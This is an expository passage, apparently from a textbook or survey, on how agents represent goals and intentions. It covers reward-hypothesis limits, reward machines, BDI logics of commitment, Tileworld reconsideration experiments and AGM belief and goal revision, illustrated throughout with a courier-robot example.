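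Agents usually need both goals to achieve and goals to maintain, which Sifakis (2026) calls transient and invariant goals in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. Sifakis argues that transient goals ensure progress and invariant goals prevent bad outcomes, but neither kind does both. For example, a courier robot whose only goal was never to misdeliver a package could meet that goal by staying in its charging bay forever. If the two kinds conflict, a designer can rank them by priority.

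Maintenance goals are hard to program because, to keep φ true, an agent has to foresee which of its actions would make φ false and avoid them. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore implement a weaker version, □(¬φ → ◇φ), in which the agent waits for φ to fail and then restores it. This is enough when a battery falls to 19%, because the agent can recharge it, but not when the agent has promised never to hand a confidential parcel to a stranger.

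The perform goal, unlike the other three, is about actions. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish a goal's declarative aspect, a description of the state sought, from its procedural aspect, a set of plans for achieving it. Suppose the courier's instruction is "go to room B and put the parcel on the desk". If the recipient has moved to room A, the courier can still carry out every step and count the goal as met. If the goal were instead "the recipient has the parcel", the courier would have to make another plan. An advantage of the procedure is that the courier can easily tell when it has finished.

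### Which tasks a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what can determine the number. The number is usually a *Markov reward*, which, like the POMDP's R, does not depend on earlier steps.

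Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which the reward should place above all other policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some pairs and may leave others unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

For each type, they proved that there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward captures. Abel and Ho informally restated this as the claim that every finite environment has such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, rewards can express every set of acceptable policies.

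The central counterexample of Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. In a version with the courier, it makes two trips between floors and chooses lift 1 or lift 2 each time. The building manager wants it to use each lift once, to spread the wear. The state records which trip the courier is on, but not which lift it took before. The rewards for taking lift 1 and lift 2 on the second trip are y₁ and y₂.

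- "Lift 1, then lift 2" must beat "lift 1, then lift 1", so y₂ > y₁.
- "Lift 2, then lift 1" must beat "lift 2, then lift 2", so y₁ > y₂.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set under some Markov reward. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must consist of every policy that always picks from those lists. The manager's two acceptable policies put both lifts on both lists, so the set must also contain the two unacceptable policies. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

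These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies within a set became less alike. The researchers also found a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its answer depends on the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

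If the designer wants one particular policy that chooses a definite action in each state, there is always a reward that makes that policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the designer can give +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know what the courier should do in every state, which is usually the problem the courier was meant to solve.

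Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between outcomes instead. An outcome is a history of observations and actions, and a lottery gives a probability to each of several histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
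- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

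The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u over histories. They are already enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history, since the designer can define the reward for each step as the utility that the step adds. The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. If t·h is the history h with step t in front, then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

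where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) acts as a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

The manager's request violates the fifth axiom. After a first trip in lift 1, the better second trip is in lift 2, and after a first trip in lift 2, the better second trip is in lift 1. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase it, but cannot reverse it.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose the sender wants the fastest delivery policy whose chance of misdelivery is at most 10%. The sender prefers a slow policy with a 5% chance to a fast one with a 15% chance, because only the slow one meets the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with a third that never misdelivers lowers the chances to 2.5% and 7.5%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the sender prefers the one that contains the fast policy. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show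 that goals with a limit on an expected quantity can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

Completeness is also a substantial assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that reward functions can only encode goals whose values are all comparable. If a sender cannot say whether a lost parcel is better or worse than a breach of the recipient's privacy, the sender has no reward function to give the courier. The designer can still pick numbers for the two outcomes, but would then be deciding a comparison that the sender left open.

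### Adding memory to the state

The lift problem disappears if the state records which lift the courier took first. A *reward machine* adds this kind of memory systematically. It is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of machine states, a list of events, a rule for how events change the machine state, and a reward for each move between states. It also has a starting state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. A separate *labelling function* identifies which events have just happened in the environment.

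For the lifts, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ if the courier takes lift 1, or to u₂ if it takes lift 2. From u₁, taking lift 2 leads to the accepting state with a reward of 1, and taking lift 1 again leads to the rejecting state with a reward of 0. From u₂, the same rules apply with the lifts swapped. The reward depends on the history, but it is Markov over pairs of an environment state and a machine state, so standard learning algorithms apply. The courier's policy must also depend on the pair. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a policy without memory on the pairs corresponds to a policy with finite memory in the original environment.

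The same approach can work for temporal-logic goals. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the standard method, which translates a formula over finite runs into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the environment's state. In LTL, the manager's request is ◇lift₁ ∧ ◇lift₂.

Some goals that penalize risk have the same structure. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. This goal violates the fifth axiom, but satisfies it once the state includes the first result. More memory does not fix the goal of the sender with the 10% limit, because that goal violates independence.

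A machine with finitely many states also cannot count without limit. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), it can distinguish only histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It could specify that a courier must visit two rooms in order, but not that the courier must make exactly as many deliveries to room A as to room B over an unlimited number of days. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the finite-state machine with a richer specification language that can count.

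All of this assumes the labelling function is right. Suppose the courier must find the recipient and collect a signed form, then take the form to the front desk. If it relies on the badge reader to tell whether it has found the recipient, it will sometimes move to the second stage too early. Parac and colleagues handle such errors by keeping a probability for each machine state, much as the courier keeps a probability for each room. Their method also learns the machine from noisy event records. It performed about as well as methods given handwritten machines, and better than a recurrent neural network.

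### Goals about states and goals about observations

The courier's reward function is defined over hidden states, such as the recipient's actual location, whereas a preferred distribution in Levine's version of active inference is defined only over observations. This difference hardly matters when the courier can observe the full state, but with a faulty sensor, the two specifications can lead it to give the parcel to different people.

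*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) mainly studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment when the agent pursues goals written in a fragment of LTL. The goals are conditions on hidden states and actions, but the policy depends only on observations and past actions, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, an agent that moves at random will still eventually reach any given state, provided every state can be reached from every other, but it will have no sign that it has arrived.

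The courier has a milder version of this problem. After a delivery it observes only a blank, so its belief in success stays at 0.94 even when the parcel has gone to the wrong room. Agents built on the design of van Riemsdijk and colleagues drop an achievement goal once they *believe* they have achieved it. Under this rule, if belief requires certainty, the courier never drops the goal. If a probability of 0.9 is enough, it drops the goal even after a wrong delivery. A query goal has the same weakness, because a confident false belief satisfies it.

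Cifuentes suggests avoiding this oddity by stating goals in terms of observations. The agent can then check its own success, but it no longer needs to know the underlying world to act optimally. Suppose the courier's goal is for the reader to name room A at some point. If the recipient is in room B, each reading still names A with probability 0.2, so a courier that keeps querying will succeed after five readings on average. A goal that looks more sensible is to leave the parcel in the room that the reader last named. The courier can always achieve this with one reading, but one parcel in five goes to the wrong room.

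Bowling and colleagues allow a third kind of goal, which is about what the designer observes. For example, the sender might phone the recipient the next day and score the delivery based on the answer. The courier then does not rely on its own reader to judge success, although the sender can also be deceived. If the courier receives the score, the score becomes one of its observations, and it could not tell a forged score from a real one.

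A goal about states does not protect the courier from a bad sensor either. If the reader is wrong 35% of the time and the courier still assumes 20%, it will deliver at a lead of two, when its chance of being right is only about 78%. Once the courier learns the true error rate, its reward function favours giving up, but the goal of leaving the parcel in the room last named gives it no reason to change anything.

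## Intentions and how firmly an agent keeps them

A courier with one parcel has time to work out its best action after every badge reading. With eight parcels for eight rooms, it has 40,320 possible delivery orders. If it compares them all again at every metre, it may arrive after the recipients have gone home. BDI agents avoid this by committing to a choice. Once the courier has chosen room A as its next stop, it only has to find a way there.

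Bratman's idea is that agents use their intentions to focus their reasoning. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff contrast this with classical decision theory, which assumes an agent can list and weigh every alternative before it acts. But an agent that never reconsiders its intentions will, for example, carry a parcel to an office that is now empty, so a theory of intention must also specify when the agent may drop one.

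### The reasoning cycle

The full BDI cycle has six steps, starting with the belief revision, option generation and filtering described earlier. Here is how one round might go for the courier.

1. *Revise beliefs.* The reader names room A for the second time in a row, and the courier records that the recipient is there.
2. *Generate options.* It could deliver the parcel, recharge, or collect another parcel from the front desk.
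3. *Filter the options into intentions.* The battery is at 60%, so it commits to the delivery.
4. *Find a plan.* Agiollo and Omicini note that most BDI systems do not compute plans but select from ones written in advance. The courier retrieves "go to the room, then hand over the parcel".
5. *Act.* It carries out the first step of the plan.
6. *Decide whether to reconsider.* After its next observation, it either repeats steps 2 and 3 or continues with the plan it has.

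The sixth step has to be much cheaper than the second and third. Otherwise the courier would save nothing by skipping them.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a logic of intention on Bratman's philosophy. Intention is not a basic ingredient of their logic, because they define it using belief, choice and time. A possible world in the logic is one complete course of events. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and it chooses whatever is true in all the worlds it has selected from among those. The basic unit of commitment is the *persistent goal*, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write out in full. For a single agent, the definition is

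P-GOAL(φ) ≡ CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

- CHOOSE(LATER φ) means that in every chosen world φ is false now but becomes true later.
- BEL(¬φ) means that the agent believes φ is false now. The courier cannot have the goal of delivering a parcel that it thinks it has already delivered.
- The BEFORE clause is the commitment. Before the agent stops choosing φ, it must come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

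Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker, *relativised* commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes some further condition holds, for example that the sender has cancelled the order.

An intention to perform an action a is a particular kind of persistent goal:

INTEND₁(a) ≡ P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark means a test of whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If a software fault opens the tray just as the courier passes the recipient, the recipient gets the parcel, but the courier has not carried out an intention to open the tray.

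An intention to make a condition p true has more parts:

INTEND₂(p) ≡ P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?)) ∧ ¬CHOOSE(¬HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?))

Here the agent is committed to having carried out some sequence of actions e that ends with p true. Just before starting e, it must have believed that it was about to carry out some sequence e′, not necessarily the same as e, that would bring about p. It must also not have chosen that e fail to bring about p. The agent can therefore start with only a rough idea of how it will succeed, but reaching p does not fulfil the intention if the agent was trying to avoid reaching it through e.

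Munindar Singh found three faults in this theory, and Creel and colleagues tried to repair them. The first is that, under certain conditions, one of the theory's theorems guarantees that a persistent goal will come true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent eventually drops every goal. If the agent never comes to believe a persistent goal impossible, it can drop the goal only when it believes the goal achieved. If that belief is always correct, the goal must come true. Under these conditions, a courier could sit in its charging bay with the persistent goal that a parcel arrives, and the theorem would guarantee the delivery.

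The second fault is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Once the courier has queried the badge reader, it believes that it has just done so, but a persistent goal requires it to believe that it hasn't. So its second query can't be intentional, even though it nearly always needs one. Singh's third objection is that an agent must know every step towards an intention in advance, so it can't switch between two half-formed plans.

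Creel and colleagues attach an expected outcome to each intended action, so the courier's second query differs from the first because it should produce a second reading. They also distinguish weak from strong intentions. A weak intention is a commitment to bring p about somehow. In a strong intention, the agent also believes that a particular sequence of actions will bring p about now, so it must rule out every future in which its action fails. The courier can strongly intend to enter room A, but it cannot strongly intend that the recipient get the parcel, because it hands the parcel over when it is 94% sure of the room. Creel and colleagues also assume that an agent does not put off its commitments forever.

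### Rao and Georgeff's possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. In their logic, a possible world is a *time tree*, with one past and a branching future. The branches are the actions open to the agent. When the agent is unsure about the facts, it considers several trees possible. For example, a courier with a live order that doesn't know whether the recipient is in room A or room B has two belief worlds, one for each room. In both, it can query, deliver to A, deliver to B or return the parcel.

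Goals and intentions come from pruning these trees. A *sub-world* is the same tree with some branches possibly removed. Every belief world must have a goal world that is a sub-world of it, and every goal world must have an intention world that is a sub-world of it. As with belief, an agent has a goal or intention when the condition is true in all worlds of that kind. If "query" is the only branch left in every intention world, the courier intends to query.

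The formula optional(ψ) means that ψ is true on at least one branch, and inevitable(ψ) means that ψ is true on all of them. Under the pruning rules, an agent intends an option only if that option is also one of its goals, and the option can be a goal only if the agent believes it exists. The agent need not believe it will succeed. Rao and Georgeff's trees mark successful and failed attempts separately, and their axiom linking intention to action requires the agent only to try.

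Their paper on deliberation adds probabilities and payoffs to the trees. In its example, a politician named Phil can defend his seat in the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. Retirement appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds, because he does not seriously consider it. Each belief world has a probability, and each path in a goal world has a payoff: 200 for keeping the House seat, 300 for winning a Senate seat and 100 for losing the Senate race. Phil may also commission an opinion poll before choosing. The paths with the best expected payoff become his intention worlds, which store the result so that he weighs the options only once.

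### Three commitment strategies

The trees describe an agent's intentions at one moment. To describe how long the agent keeps them, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U X)

where U means "until" and X is the condition that releases the agent from its intention.

| Commitment | X | The agent may drop the intention when |
|---|---|---|
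| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose φ is "the recipient has the parcel" and the courier learns that the recipient has emigrated. A single-minded or open-minded courier gives up. A blindly committed one must go on believing that delivery is possible, because under the pruning rules it can intend only what it believes possible, and under the blind axiom it cannot drop the intention.

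Suppose the sender cancels while the recipient is still in room A. Delivery remains possible, so the single-minded courier keeps going. The open-minded one can stop if some other rule has removed the goal. If the designer writes the sender's wishes into φ, as in the earlier version of the courier's goal, the single-minded courier stops too. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in a mixed strategy in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. A courier using this strategy would respond to a cancellation but would not keep comparing corridors after picking one.

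The "until" in the axiom allows the agent to keep its intention forever, so Rao and Georgeff add another axiom that requires it to give up every intention eventually. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually come to believe this. If its beliefs are always true, it does succeed. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which is much the same gap that Singh found in the earlier theory.

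They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and still believes after each one that its goal is achievable. Rao and Georgeff think it reasonable to expect an agent to keep its beliefs in this way "in a world free of surprises", but a faulty badge reader can surprise a courier that relies on it.

### The tooth and the pain

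The *side-effect problem* is that many logics of intention imply that an agent intends the side effects it is certain its intended actions will have. For example, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that the filling will hurt, without intending the pain. If she did intend the pain, she would have to treat an effective anaesthetic as an obstacle and look for another way to feel pain.

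In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient chooses only worlds she considers possible, and the filling comes with pain in all of those, so she chooses the pain too. They respond that she is not committed to it. If she later stops believing that fillings hurt, she can stop choosing the pain before it has happened or become impossible. The third clause in the definition of a persistent goal forbids this. Rao and Georgeff object that this defence depends on her changing her mind, so it fails for a patient who remains certain of the pain throughout.

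Their own logic avoids the problem differently. Each belief world needs a matching goal world, but there may also be goal worlds that match no belief world, and in one of these the filling can be painless. Pain is then not a goal, because it does not occur in every goal world, even if the patient is certain that it will come. She can still plan for the pain she expects, for example by bringing a painkiller.

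This solution is somewhat artificial, because it works only if the patient's goal worlds include one that she believes cannot happen. In the deliberation paper, Rao and Georgeff also require every goal world to be a sub-world of a belief world. Removing branches from a tree in which every filling hurts can't produce a painless filling, so the pain becomes a goal again. They call these conditions very strong and refer to other work in which they relax them.

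Neither of their versions handles consequences that follow by logic alone. An agent in this system intends every logical consequence of its intentions and every logical truth, such as "the tooth hurts or it does not".

### How often to reconsider

The axioms state when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check whether to do so. Researchers studied this in *Tileworld*, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block its path, and holes appear and disappear at random.

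David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a simplified version of Tileworld in 1991. They removed the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of the holes that appeared. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step.

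Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better in fast-changing worlds, because they noticed when their target had gone and could switch to a new hole that had opened nearby.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge extended the experiments in 2000 by varying how much of the grid the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked. The best policy again depended on the environment. In 2001 they tested an agent that set its own level of commitment while running. It used a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action, which the agent should take only if its estimated benefit exceeds that of simply acting. They measured the agent's effectiveness, how much of each plan it completed before replanning, and how many actions it took. This agent outperformed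 agents with a fixed policy.

However, boldness may look better in Tileworld than it would in the courier's building. An agent that keeps heading for a hole that has vanished loses only time, while a courier that hands a parcel to the wrong person cannot undo the mistake.

The courier's reward function assigns a value to reconsidering. Suppose room A leads by two readings and the courier has set off to deliver there. A second reader on the way sends it one more reading, without penalty.

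If the reading indicates room A, the lead rises to three and delivering is still best, so reconsidering would not change the plan. If it indicates room B, the lead falls to one, and querying again is worth 2.29 more than delivering. The agent should then reconsider, as long as the penalty for deliberating is less than 2.29.

The courier expects a reading of B with probability 4/17, so deliberating after every reading gains it only about 0.54 on average. If deliberating subtracts 1 from that gain, the cautious policy is worse than never reconsidering. The best policy is to deliberate only when the reading contradicts the current target, which takes little computation to check. Such a test is harder to find for agents in general. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani argues that the detailed principles proposed so far are either too specific to one task or too computationally demanding.

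### Commitment in agent programs

AgentSpeak, a programming language based on an early BDI system, implements the cycle with a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a body of actions and subgoals. One of the courier's plans might read

`+!deliver(P) : recipient(P, Room) <- !go_to(Room); hand_over(P).`

When the agent acquires the goal of delivering parcel P and believes it knows the recipient's room, it adopts the subgoal of going there and then hands over the parcel. In each cycle the agent updates its beliefs, selects one event, finds the plans whose trigger and condition match, and picks one. It then carries out the next step of one of its intentions. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. The weighing of options from steps 2 and 3 is reduced to a few selection functions that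 the programmer can customise.

This design can leave the agent without a record of why it is doing something. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Typically, a low-battery event triggers the plan directly, and the goal of keeping the battery charged exists only in the programmer's mind. Bordini and colleagues require every plan to have an explicit goal and place reactions to events inside the plans they serve.

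They also give each plan a *goal condition*, which the agent checks at the start of its reasoning in every cycle. If the recipient meets the courier in the corridor and takes the parcel, the delivery plan's goal condition becomes true, and the agent drops the plan along with every subgoal stacked above it. It checks the stack from the bottom up, because dropping a plan there removes the most unnecessary work. The checks take some computation, but without them the courier would still go to room A with nothing to deliver.

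The language GOAL stores goals as descriptions of desired states and selects actions with rules that refer to both beliefs and goals. It removes a goal automatically once the agent believes the goal is fully achieved. The default is therefore blind commitment, although programmers can write rules that drop goals earlier.

Other agents reconsider a task when the reasons for it change. Wray and Laird, in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, describe agents that record which beliefs led to each subtask and delete the subtask when they drop one of those beliefs. However, conclusions that the agent stores and does not recompute can become outdated. In one example, a simulated fighter pilot counts more enemy planes than friendly ones and chooses a defensive attack. An enemy plane then flees, making the numbers equal, and the pilot should switch to an offensive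 attack. It stays on the defensive because the old count is still in memory. Wray and Laird have the architecture keep stored conclusions consistent with the beliefs behind them, so that programmers do not have to foresee every such case.

The courier's intention to deliver to room A would rest on the beliefs that the order is live and that room A leads by at least two readings. Another reading of A changes neither belief, but a reading of B removes the second, and the courier then reconsiders the intention without first having compared other options.

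## Logical rules for revising beliefs and goals

When an agent loses a belief, it may have to give up other beliefs, and then the goals that depended on them. Suppose the courier believes that the recipient is in room A and that nobody locks an occupied room. These beliefs imply that room A is unlocked, but the courier finds the door locked. It must give up at least one of its two original beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which.

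### The AGM postulates

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions for rational belief revision, now called the AGM postulates after their initials. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it. K∗φ is the agent's set of beliefs after it learns φ, and Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows from X. The table lists the eight postulates from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates*.

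| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. |
| 2 | φ ∈ K∗φ | It accepts the new information. |
| 3 | K∗φ ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {φ}) | It adds nothing beyond what follows from φ and its old beliefs. |
| 4 | If ¬φ ∉ K, then Cn(K ∪ {φ}) ⊆ K∗φ | If φ does not contradict its old beliefs, it keeps them all. |
| 5 | If K and φ are each consistent, so is K∗φ | It does not fall into contradiction. |
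| 6 | If φ and ψ are equivalent, K∗φ = K∗ψ | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| 7 | K∗(φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ Cn(K∗φ ∪ {ψ}) | Learning φ and ψ together adds nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| 8 | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then Cn(K∗φ ∪ {ψ}) ⊆ K∗(φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ, learning both together gives everything that adding ψ afterwards would give. |

Postulates 3 and 4 express *minimal change*. If φ is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and keeps everything else. If φ contradicts them, as in the locked door example, postulate 4 does not apply, and postulate 3 excludes nothing because everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent has to choose how to revise its beliefs.

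Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed in 1991 that this choice amounts to ranking possible worlds by plausibility. A possible world here is one way of making every basic sentence true or false. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) restates their theorem. If the sentence ψ sums up the old beliefs, a revision rule satisfies the postulates exactly when there is an ordering ≤ψ such that

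Mod(ψ ∘ φ) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ)

where ψ ∘ φ is the revised belief and Mod(φ) is the set of worlds in which φ is true. After learning φ, the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where φ is true. The ordering must put the worlds that fit the old beliefs level with each other and ahead of all the rest. The courier's ordering might look like this, with lower ranks more plausible.

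| Recipient | Room A | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| in A | unlocked | 0 |
| in B | unlocked | 1 |
| in B | locked | 1 |
| in A | locked | 2 |

When the courier finds the door locked, the most plausible remaining world has the recipient in room B. The courier therefore gives up its belief about the recipient and keeps its belief about occupied rooms. If the last two ranks were swapped, it would conclude that someone had locked the recipient in. Both revisions satisfy all eight postulates.

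The postulates therefore leave the hardest part, choosing the ordering, to the designer. Pollock and Gillies (2000) argue in *Belief revision and epistemology* that a workable theory must consider the arguments that support each belief, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. For example, two couriers with exactly the same beliefs might both believe the recipient is in room A, one because of five badge readings and the other because of an old staff list. The second should give up that belief more readily. A designer can build this difference into the ordering, but the postulates do not require it.

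Under Postulate 2, one faulty reading would also overrule any number of earlier ones if the courier revised by "the recipient is in room B" whenever the badge reader named B. The courier should instead revise by "the reader named room B". Van Zee and colleagues say that their rules apply to information the agent has already decided to accept, so a separate mechanism has to make that decision.

### Learning about the world and learning that it changed

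Katsuno and Mendelzon also distinguished *revision*, in which an agent learns more about a fixed situation, from *update*, in which it learns that the situation has changed. Suppose the courier knows that exactly one of rooms A and B is locked, but not which. If a colleague says that room A is the locked one, the courier can conclude by revision that room B is open.

If the colleague instead says that the caretaker has just gone to room A and made sure it is locked, the courier can't conclude anything about room B. Perhaps A was already locked and B is open, or B was the locked room and now both are locked. To update, the agent works out how the change would affect each world it considered possible. The courier has to give up its belief that only one room is locked, although the news did not contradict that belief, so update violates postulate 4.

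The POMDP's belief formula does both jobs, with its prediction step acting as an update and its weighting step as a revision.

### Evidence that had probability zero

The weighting step fails when the agent observes something it had considered impossible. Suppose the courier's map gives probability 0 to every state in which room A is locked, and in the courier's model an unlocked door always opens. If the courier tries the door and it doesn't open, the probability of this observation, Pr(o | b, a), is 0, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no new belief state. AGM revision still gives an answer because the ordering also ranks worlds the agent had ruled out. With the ranks above, the courier concludes that the recipient is in room B.

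A designer can avoid the division by zero by giving every state some probability. If "in B, locked" starts at 0.0009 and "in A, locked" at 0.0001, the courier ends up 90% sure of room B. The designer then has to specify how plausible very unlikely states are relative to each other, much like the information in an AGM ordering. The probabilities also record the remaining 10% chance of room A, which a set of sentences cannot express.

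### Repeated revision

The AGM postulates constrain each revision separately. Suppose the courier has learned that room A is locked and concluded that the recipient is in room B. The caretaker then admits misreading the door number, and room A is unlocked after all. The courier should presumably return to its original belief that the recipient is in room A. However, the postulates allow it to keep believing that the recipient is in room B, because they do not require the ordering after the first revision to resemble the one before it.

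Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl closed this gap in 1997. They applied revision to an *epistemic state*, which includes the ordering as well as the beliefs, and added four postulates. In terms of the ordering, when the agent learns φ:

- worlds where φ is true keep their order relative to each other;
- worlds where φ is false keep theirs;
- a φ-world that was more plausible than a world without φ stays more plausible;
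- a φ-world that was at least as plausible as a world without φ stays at least as plausible.

The rule about worlds where φ is false solves the courier's problem. Learning that room A was locked did not change the order of the worlds where it is unlocked, so the most plausible of those worlds still has the recipient in room A.

The same rule can make an agent forget too much. Suppose the first message had been "room A is locked and the recipient is in room B", and the correction was only "room A is unlocked". The first message is false in every world where room A is unlocked, so those worlds keep their old order. The courier goes back to believing that the recipient is in room A, although nobody has withdrawn the claim that the recipient is in room B.

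### Three jobs and a locked door

Logicians have written much less about revising goals than about revising beliefs. To compare the main proposals, suppose the courier has one battery charge and three jobs to finish today. The benefit of a job is its value minus the cost of doing it.

| Job | Priority | Battery needed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel to room A | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| Deliver the crate to room C | 2 | 90% | 6 |
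| Deliver the letter to room D | 3 | 20% | 4 |

The courier has enough charge to deliver either the parcel and the letter or the crate alone, so it plans to deliver the parcel and the letter. Before it sets out, it learns that room A will be locked all day. Depending on the theory, it should keep its plan, deliver only the letter, or switch to the crate.

### Goals that only the sender can change

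*Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) uses the *situation calculus*, a logic that describes a changing world by the sequence of actions taken so far. The agent adopts a goal when someone requests it, unless it already has a conflicting goal. It drops the goal only when the same requester cancels the request. This is close to the restriction suggested earlier for the courier's goal-revision rule ρ.

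To process a cancellation, the agent works out what it would want if the request had never arrived, then reapplies the later requests it accepted. Minimal change here means undoing exactly one request. This requires only the agent's history, not a ranking of its goals.

When requests conflict, the agent keeps the older one. If the three requests arrived in order of priority, the courier turned down the crate because it had already accepted the parcel. It will not reconsider the crate if the parcel's sender later cancels, because the cancellation restores only what the parcel request removed. Shapiro and colleagues would like an agent to favour its owner's requests but leave this to future work, so a stranger who asks first can currently block the owner.

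The locked door is neither a request nor a cancellation, so the courier keeps the goal of delivering the parcel. This creates a problem because the formal definition makes a condition a goal if it holds in every future that the agent wants and that starts from a situation it considers possible. Once the courier knows that the parcel cannot arrive, no future meets both requirements, so every condition counts as a goal, including misdelivery.

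### Choosing again from the full list

Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, fix this by keeping the list of requests separate from the goals the agent pursues. The agent goes down the list in order of priority and accepts each request that is compatible with its beliefs and with the requests it has already accepted. After learning about the lock, the courier skips the parcel and accepts the crate, which leaves too little charge for the letter.

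*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) uses much the same procedure. Each *prioritised goal* is a set of acceptable futures. The agent starts with all the futures it knows to be possible and narrows them down one goal at a time, skipping any goal that would leave none. The goals it doesn't skip are its *chosen goals*, or intentions. The skipped goals become inactive but stay on the list unless the agent explicitly drops them. In this framework, the courier also switches to the crate and abandons the letter, although nothing has happened to room D.

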